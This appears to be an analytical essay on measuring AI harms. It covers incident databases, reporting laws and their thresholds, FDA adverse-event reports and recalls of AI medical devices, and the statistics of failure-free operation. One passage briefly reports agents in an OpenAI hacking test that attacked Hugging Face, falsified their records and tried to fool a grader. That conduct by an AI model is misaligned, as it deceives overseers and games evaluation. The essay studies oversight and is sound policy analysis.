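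*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) sorts 202 privacy and ethics cases from AIAAIC, all from 2023 and 2024, into 13 types across four stages of a system's life. It reports that developers and the organisations using the systems disclosed few of the incidents, that poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law caused many of them, and that few led to legal action or correction. The finding about disclosure is credible, since it concerns who brought the cases to light. The finding about causes is weaker, because an outsider can see that a company broke a privacy law much more easily than that its engineers chose the wrong training data, and the paper acknowledges that internal failures are underrepresented. Corrections are also harder to see from outside. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually don't announce that they have retrained a model, whereas lawsuits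 are reported in the news.

Company filings are also public records, but they contain more warnings about AI than reports of incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings to the US securities regulator by over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, although many of the passages were generic. This rise doesn't show that the companies' systems failed more often, because a company can mention a risk without having had an incident.

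### What a rising count means

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use of AI triples, harms per use fall by half and the share of harms recorded doubles, the number of recorded incidents triples even though each use has become safer. The recent growth of the AI Incident Database shows how little the count alone can tell us. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, about 36 a month, ending at 1470. By late September the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed Incident 1697, so the pace had risen to roughly 48 a month. But Atherton warns that not all new entries describe new events. Contributors may have worked through older cases, and more people were using AI. Incident 1697 is about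 a police officer who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, and nothing in the headline suggests that the reader malfunctioned.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

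| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| With a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, harmful responses rose by 1.6 million, or about 70 percent, while each conversation became safer. Someone who saw only the increase would conclude that chatbots were getting worse, but might overlook it if shown only the risk per conversation.

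The estimates are rough. OpenAI says that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and the estimates apply the same rate to every other chatbot. This is doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The totals in the second row are also probably too high, because OpenAI measured its models' responses on deliberately challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at about 59 percent, and the probability that both rose at about 10 percent. In the remaining cases they couldn't tell.

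Comparing two years cancels out a bias only if the bias stays the same, so their argument that trends are more reliable than totals depends on a stable bias. Journalists' interest in AI has not been stable, and a single famous lawsuit can teach thousands of people to recognise a harm they would previously have blamed on something else.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run for decades, collects voluntary reports and merges those about the same event. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA states that the reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. People choose what to report, so a jump in reports of runway confusion could mean that confusion increased or that a campaign asked pilots to report it. If these limits apply to such a well-respected system, they also apply to a database of AI incidents drawn from news articles.

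A count of incidents is much more useful when someone has measured what share of incidents gets recorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that official US systems received reports of 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. With that share reported, a doubling in collisions would be visible in the count.

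The overlap between databases can be used to estimate the missing share of AI incidents if the databases collect incidents independently. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 are in both. The second has half of the first one's incidents, so if it collected them independently, it probably has half of all incidents, and the total is about 400. But if contributors to both databases read the same newspapers, the overlap will be larger than chance and the estimate too low. Incidents that never reach a newspaper won't affect the overlap at all. Kumar and colleagues don't estimate the missing share from their own duplicates, for much the same reason.

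### Why those who know stay silent

Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they have the logs and the engineers. McGregor hoped in 2018 that companies and governments would run and share their own databases, but writes that after eight years this has largely not happened.

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to write incident records to liability. To win damages, a victim has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes a harm and often its cause. In a lawsuit, the victim's lawyers can demand that the company hand over the record. The risk has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction whose outcome could affect roughly two thousand similar pending suits. The people best placed to write an honest account of a failure therefore have a good reason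 to avoid writing one. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without using the word "harm".

Governments have shared information about software security weaknesses for decades, and companies mostly accept this because it helps them too. But a public record of harms helps people sue companies, so powerful companies resist it politically. McGregor notes that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish such data about ordinary products is still contested. Advocates continue to ask for a public record of AI harms. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a nonprofit, called for a national database. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the terms and open a path to federal reporting.

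McGregor bases this account on long experience and many conversations, not on a measurement of why companies stay silent. Embarrassment or a failure to notice incidents could also explain some of the silence. But the account fits what other industries have found. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that a single system rarely succeeds at both teaching people about failures and punishing those responsible. An engineer who expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a report. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

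McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the records into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability, and advises governments to start with security incidents. This would probably make products safer, but a hospital that wants to know how often a product fails would learn little, because companies would keep the evidence to themselves.

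### What companies must report by law

The EU's AI Act lays down two reporting duties. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, a legal category for uses with serious consequences, and sends reports to national authorities. Article 55 concerns the most powerful general-purpose models and sends reports to the EU's AI Office. Both apply to a "serious incident", which has to lead directly or indirectly to one of these:

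- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses. They have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. According to MIT's automated classification, only 26 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) involve systems that would be high-risk under the Act.

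California's SB 53 is in force, but it is narrower. It applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and only to a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

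New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The amended Act uses California's definition instead.

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The attack injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident in the state's definition, and a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe, which rules out the second. The fourth kind is closer, because some agents falsified their records and many were trying to fool a grader. OpenAI was running a test of hacking, and it is debatable whether the test was also designed to provoke deception. But a developer would still have to conclude that the deception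 showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it has an incentive to decide that in its own favour. New York's law would apply the same standard.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required this. GovAI proposes that reporting duties cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which would address the liability that McGregor describes.

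More reporting to governments won't necessarily add entries to the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU authorities have no mandate to publish or combine the reports, and that neither California nor New York requires public disclosure. Laws that require frontier developers to report incidents also don't cover anyone else. Matias and Zhang point out that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that runs on freely available models and adapts its strategy as it moves from device to device. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it.

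## Adverse event reports and recalls of medical devices

Laws that make AI developers report failures are new, but makers of medical devices in the United States have had to report failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for about three decades. The FDA, which also decides which devices may be sold, publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). By autumn 2025 the agency had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, double the number at the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

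### What goes into MAUDE

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers, importers and the hospitals that use a device must all report adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Reportable events can result from users' mistakes as well as from faults in the device. Health professionals and others can report voluntarily.

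This duty should make MAUDE more complete than a collection of news articles. But the reporting is still mostly passive, because manufacturers can report only the events they hear about. MAUDE also contains no exposure data, since someone who reports a wrong blood glucose reading doesn't have to say how many readings the same meter got right. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

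Even counting the reports about AI is difficult, because the FDA has no product code that marks a device as using AI. Researchers start from the agency's list of AI devices, which it says is not comprehensive, and search MAUDE for the devices' names or clearance numbers. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, did this for devices cleared up to July 2023. They found about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues did, although the two lists of devices are similar in length.

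| Search | AI devices on the list | Reports found |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, up to November 2024 | 691 | 489 |
| Babic and colleagues, 2010 to 2023 | 823 | 943 |
| Reuters, 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | at least 1,401 |

Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The other 655 may have worked well, hospitals may hardly have used them, or their errors may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

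### Events with little connection to AI

Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues collected, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both deaths involved users of the Dario blood glucose meter, which shows readings in a phone app. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, and it later emerged that his death was unrelated to the meter. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter had contributed. The two death reports therefore give no reason to think that an AI device caused a death.

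Two products account for 63 percent of the reports. A Biomerieux system that identifies microbes has 319 and the Dario meter has 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of reports on AI devices, compared with about 85 percent for other devices. Their table, which sorts the reports by product code, contradicts the first figure. The four largest codes hold 776 reports, or 82 percent, and it takes twelve of the twenty codes to reach 98 percent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reports are more concentrated for AI devices than for other devices.

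A product may also have many reports because its manufacturer is careful. Babic and colleagues suggest this for the two products with the most reports, and some of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely has only two reports, but in both it failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again.

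Many reports lack details that an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event. The date is missing from 32 percent and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent, compared with 22 and 13 percent for medical devices in general. The location matters especially for AI devices because their performance can change when the data at a site differ from the training data (distribution shift).

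Researchers who read the full text of such reports often can't tell whether the AI contributed. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports, judged about a quarter to be possibly related to AI, and could not decide about another third. Reuters used a cruder method, a word search, and found that at least 115 of its 1,401 reports, or 8 percent, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. This method would miss a report in which a doctor wrote only that the reading was wrong, and it would include software faults unrelated to machine learning.

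Manufacturers often investigate these events themselves, and they have an interest in clearing their own devices. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed. Its account may be right, but outsiders can't check it because Medtronic declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

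An error made by a person can still be evidence about the safety of the system. In January 2019 a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses scans to assess blood flow in the arteries of the heart, and the result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts rather than its software, so Babic and colleagues think that "injury" was the wrong label. But the reporting rules include user error, and a patient who relies on the result depends on the analyst as much as on the software. The report is therefore good evidence that the deployed system can miss a blocked artery, though it is poor evidence about the algorithm.

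Babic and colleagues also mention research on reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that users' errors and the ways people apply AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. This could partly be a reporting effect, because a broken scanner gets reported whether or not it hurts anyone, while a user who makes a harmless mistake has little reason to tell the manufacturer.

### Errors that no single patient reveals

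An adverse event report describes one event, but some failures of machine learning show up only across many patients. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The model is badly miscalibrated, but a doctor who saw one of the healthy patients would have no malfunction to report, because a well-calibrated model would also give some healthy people an 80 percent chance.

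Distribution shift is also hard to recognize from individual errors, because a model that becomes less accurate makes more errors of the kind it always made, and each one looks like ordinary bad luck. Theory predicts this kind of failure for machine learning in particular, and MAUDE is badly suited to recording it, so a lack of such reports is no evidence against the theory. Doctors may also stop looking at a tool they find useless, and nobody has to report that.

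Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about important changes in a model's training data or conditions of use, and test whether the model treats similar patients alike. They also discuss labels listing the groups of people on whom the manufacturer tested the device. Each of these measures would help a hospital decide what to check. Somebody still has to compare a model's outputs with what patients turned out to have, as trials of medical AI do, to find out how often the model is wrong.

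### Two kinds of defibrillator

Even with a denominator, comparing products by their adverse event reports can mislead if people report one product more readily than another. Implanted defibrillators, which are not AI devices, provide a good test because researchers have also compared two types in randomised trials. A defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it a shock if the rhythm becomes life-threatening. The transvenous type has a wire that runs through a vein into the heart, while the subcutaneous type has its wire under the skin, outside the blood vessels. Both types sometimes give an *inappropriate shock*, one that the patient did not need.

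Hauser, Desouki and Stanberry compared four years of MAUDE reports about Boston Scientific's subcutaneous and transvenous defibrillators. They found about 5,362 relevant reports for subcutaneous devices and 781 for transvenous ones. Inappropriate shocks came to 3.5 percent of the number of subcutaneous devices distributed and 0.2 percent for transvenous devices, a ratio of more than 17 to 1. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* (Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan, 2025) discusses this result.

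Monkhouse and colleagues contrast this with trials and large registries, which they say show comparable rates. They cite PRAETORIAN, a trial that randomly assigned patients to one type or the other. But the trial's main result combined inappropriate shocks with complications from the device. *RV lead placement* reports that the combined figures after four years were 15.1 percent for the subcutaneous type and 15.7 percent for the transvenous type. These figures were close because two opposite differences roughly cancelled out. The paper adds that inappropriate shocks were more common with the subcutaneous type, and complications such as infection were more common with the transvenous type.

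Newer evidence confirms that the shock rates differ. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Muhammad, Jamileh and colleagues, 2026) pools the individual records of 1,342 patients from PRAETORIAN and a second randomised trial. The hazard ratio for a first inappropriate shock was 1.61 (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 2.45). Among patients who had not yet had such a shock, those with the subcutaneous type were about 1.6 times as likely to get one at any given time as those with the transvenous type.

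The difference in the reports was therefore in the right direction but much too large. If the trials' ratio also held for the patients behind the reports, an inappropriate shock from a subcutaneous device was about 11 times as likely to appear in MAUDE as one from a transvenous device (17.5 divided by 1.61). Using the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 7 to 17. This estimate is rough because trial patients differ from other patients and several reports can concern the same patient.

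Monkhouse and colleagues offer a believable explanation. Doctors have used transvenous defibrillators for decades and often deal with an unnecessary shock without involving the manufacturer. They are less sure how to handle the subcutaneous type, so they ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer then has an event to report. Manufacturers' representatives also support operations to remove subcutaneous devices, which makes those cases likely to be reported. Doctors had removed the device in 29 percent of the subcutaneous reports, compared with 19 percent of the transvenous ones.

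A new AI product could attract extra reports in the same way, because its users are unfamiliar with it and call the manufacturer more often. It could also attract too few, if its mistakes look like ordinary bad readings. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given product. The defibrillator example shows that differences in reporting can distort a comparison tenfold, even between two products from one company that do the same job.

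### What a recall counts

A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and a correction can be as small as a change to the label. Researchers know how many products the FDA has let onto the market, so they can also count the ones that were never recalled. However, the recall rate they can calculate is per product rather than per patient, so a scanner used in a thousand hospitals counts the same as a program nobody bought.

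Even this limited denominator can reverse a conclusion. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval from the FDA, which requires clinical trials. Most other devices go through *510(k) clearance*, for which the maker need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In several earlier studies, researchers looked mainly at recalled devices, found that most had 510(k) clearance, and blamed the lack of trials. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted all the devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Of the recalled devices, 97 percent had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99 percent of all devices. Companies had recalled 27 percent of the devices with premarket approval and 11 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. After adjustment for time on the market, the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as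 high for devices with premarket approval.

Trials presumably don't make devices more dangerous. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with, and the FDA and manufacturers monitor them more closely after approval. The higher risk and closer monitoring both lead to more recalls, so the number of recalls partly reflects how closely devices are monitored.

Many recalls of AI devices also have little to do with AI. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found that companies attributed 46 percent of 162 recalls of AI devices to software, compared with 9 percent of 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices in general. But "software" covers much more than a model's errors. Lin and colleagues list AI devices that were recalled because a program might display another patient's scans,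 a system could not start up in time, or lubricating grease left marks on images of the head. Only a few of their entries, such as one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, seem to describe a model getting the answer wrong.

### Missing clinical evidence

Companies that don't test a device on patients before launch may discover more of its problems afterward. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked this by matching the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others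 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied nearly the same devices, 903 that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found 43 recalled devices (4.8 percent). They separated devices without a clinical study from those for which the public documents left the question open:

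| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

If we combine the last two rows, the odds of recall are about 3.1 times as high as in the first row, close to Lee and colleagues' result. But when Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 other characteristics, the hazard ratio for missing information fell to 1.39, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Under their model, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk of recall to one three and a half times as high.

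Ren and colleagues nevertheless count this as an association, because their threshold was an 80 percent probability that the ratio is above 1. That threshold is low, since in an ordinary analysis a characteristic with no effect would pass it in one direction or the other about 40 percent of the time. Their method pulls weak effects towards zero, which should make false positives rarer, but the result is still only weak evidence.

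They also estimated the risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology device with no reported problems. The risk was 3.7 percent (interval 1 to 13 percent) with a clinical study, 4.9 percent (2 to 17 percent) without one and 5.4 percent (2 to 19 percent) if that information was missing. The intervals overlap so much that a hospital could not use these figures to choose between two products.

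Hardware may be one reason for the smaller estimate. Companies had recalled 12 percent of the devices that combine software with equipment, such as scanners, but only 2 percent of stand-alone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If makers of equipment report clinical studies less often than makers of programs, part of the effect that they attribute to missing validation is due to hardware.

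On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model includes the problems reported for each device. If poor testing leads to faults, faults to reports and reports to a recall, then holding the reports constant hides part of the harm that poor testing does. The true effect could therefore be larger than 1.39.

Ren and colleagues collected reported problems from MAUDE and from field safety notices, the letters in which manufacturers tell customers in Europe about corrective action. Companies had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, against 2.7 percent of those that appeared in neither. Lin and colleagues, using MAUDE alone, found that companies had recalled 39 percent of the devices with reports, against 4 percent of those without. But a safety notice may announce the recall itself, and some reports may have arrived after the recall,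 so these figures can't show that a regulator who read the reports would have predicted it.

Lee and colleagues found an even stronger association with ownership. The odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, with an interval from 2.4 to 14.6. They suggest that investors push such companies to launch early. The association may instead arise because these companies sell far more units, which gives faults more chances to appear and be noticed. We can't separate the two explanations without data on use.

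### Recalled less, or recalled sooner

Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of 691 AI devices, or 5.8 percent, which they describe as lower than the rate for other 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues report that 43 percent of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. AI devices are new, which helps to explain both findings even though they seem to conflict.

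Suppose 1,000 devices enter the market on the same day and companies recall 20 of them every year. After two years there have been 40 recalls, half of them in the first year. After ten years there have been 200, a tenth of them in the first year. The devices are equally reliable throughout, but a short follow-up makes the share of devices recalled look low and the share of recalls that came early look high.

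Many AI devices are recent. More than a third of those in Lin and colleagues' study reached the market in 2021 or later, and the newest had been on sale for just over a year when the study ended. For the comparison, Lee and colleagues cite a paper by Dubin and colleagues, who followed every device for at least two years and some for twelve.

Reuters misreported the finding when it said the 43 percent was about twice the "recall rate" of comparable devices. The figure is a share of recalls, not of devices. In their first year, 3.4 percent of AI devices were recalled.

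A fairer comparison uses the risk of a first recall by a given time after clearance. Lee and colleagues report this risk for AI devices at one, three and five years. Dubin and colleagues report 12.6 percent at nine years for all 510(k) devices, or about 1.5 percent a year. The right-hand column below assumes the yearly risk was constant.

| Years since clearance | AI devices | 510(k) devices, if the risk is even |
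|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 7.2% |

So once we allow for time on the market, AI devices no longer look safer than others by this measure. Their recalls may come somewhat earlier. But if companies also recall other devices mostly in their first years on the market, the right-hand figures for those years are too low and the gap is smaller than it looks.

How AI devices compare also depends on which devices we compare them with. More than three-quarters of AI devices belong to radiology, where Dubin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 16 percent of all devices. AI devices do well against that figure, but most of them are stand-alone programs with no moving parts, while radiology includes a great deal of heavy equipment. AI devices look average when compared with plastic surgery devices. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of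 Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that companies had recalled 6.2 percent of 3,194 such devices. None of these comparisons shows whether adding machine learning to a device makes a recall more likely. To find out, we would need to compare similar devices with and without machine learning that had been on the market for the same time and in similar use.

### A surge of reports about TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System comes close to such a comparison, because it had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced the new software in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before that, and at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events by November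 2025. The later reports described injuries to at least ten people. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. A regulator should take this rise seriously, because comparing one product before and after a change avoids some of the problems of comparing two products. But the number of operations is missing. Reports would have risen just as much with no change in the failure rate if use had grown ninefold after 2021, or if use had grown less and people had also become more willing to report. The update may also have changed other parts of the software, so the device could have become worse for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

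The type of error also doesn't establish whether the machine learning caused the injuries. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. Acclarent described its machine learning as having a different function, which is to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A navigation system has to track the instruments with or without that feature. The new software could still have disturbed the tracking, but an investigator would have to show how.

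Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system to the injuries. Integra is right about what a MAUDE report can show, but the same limit applies when a device did cause the harm. The same surgeon used TruDi in both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

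To find the cause, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version of the software and, for each injury, where TruDi showed the instrument and where it actually was. The FDA now has fewer staff to request this information. Its main unit for assessing AI in medical devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, current and former employees told Reuters. Some of the evidence has reached the courts. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery, but a protective order keeps those records from the public.

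## How much operation without failure can prove

Publishing the number of TruDi operations would resolve some of the doubts about the device. But a system that has been used a known number of times without failure may still be unsafe, because its failures may be too rare to have happened yet. A record without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of uses grows.

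### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a system fails with the same probability *p*, independently of all the others. The chance that *n* uses in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the limit, we look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

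Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent after 300 failure-free uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million failure-free uses.

The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what we knew about the system beforehand.

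The rule fails if someone chooses the failure-free period after seeing the results. Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, and its developer starts counting again after every failure. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, a US research institute. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Commercial fleets are now much larger, so they can drive the required miles sooner.

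Human drivers average three deaths over that distance. A car exactly as safe as they are would therefore fail this test 95 percent of the time, and even one ten times as safe would fail it about a quarter of the time. If a death does occur, the developer can keep driving, but the target moves. These figures come from the same kind of calculation with some deaths allowed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
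|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 3 | 710 million |
| 10 | 1.6 billion |

Proving an improvement takes far longer. If the car's true death rate is λ and the human rate is *H*, the distance needed is roughly

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers, the study would need 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but the study then has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Because the difference is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion.

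Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a safety engineers' mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths for this reason. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming deaths. Counting crashes works if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided most scrapes in car parks but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at speed would look safer judged by its crashes than by the deaths it caused.

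The human rate is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock estimate that, with unreported crashes included, it could be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure. Human rates also change over time; in 1994, there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Their calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, so the number of miles actually required is higher.

### One failure in a billion hours

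Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a large fleet flies so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. An aircraft also has many systems that could each cause one.

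A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a single copy of a program would have to run without failure for three times that long to meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example uses a stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, and tests ten copies at once. The first failure would still take about 114,000 years, on average. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce that to 114 years. A product with thousands of customers can therefore build up a record that no developer could produce before release, but the customers bear the risk in the meantime.

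Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs and assuming that the trend would continue, they estimated that finding just the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold.

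The second shortcut is redundancy. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program.

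Littlewood and Strigini asked how much other evidence could help. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, they derive a simple formula. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

In one example, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. The assessor therefore essentially has to believe that the system meets the million-hour target before the test begins.

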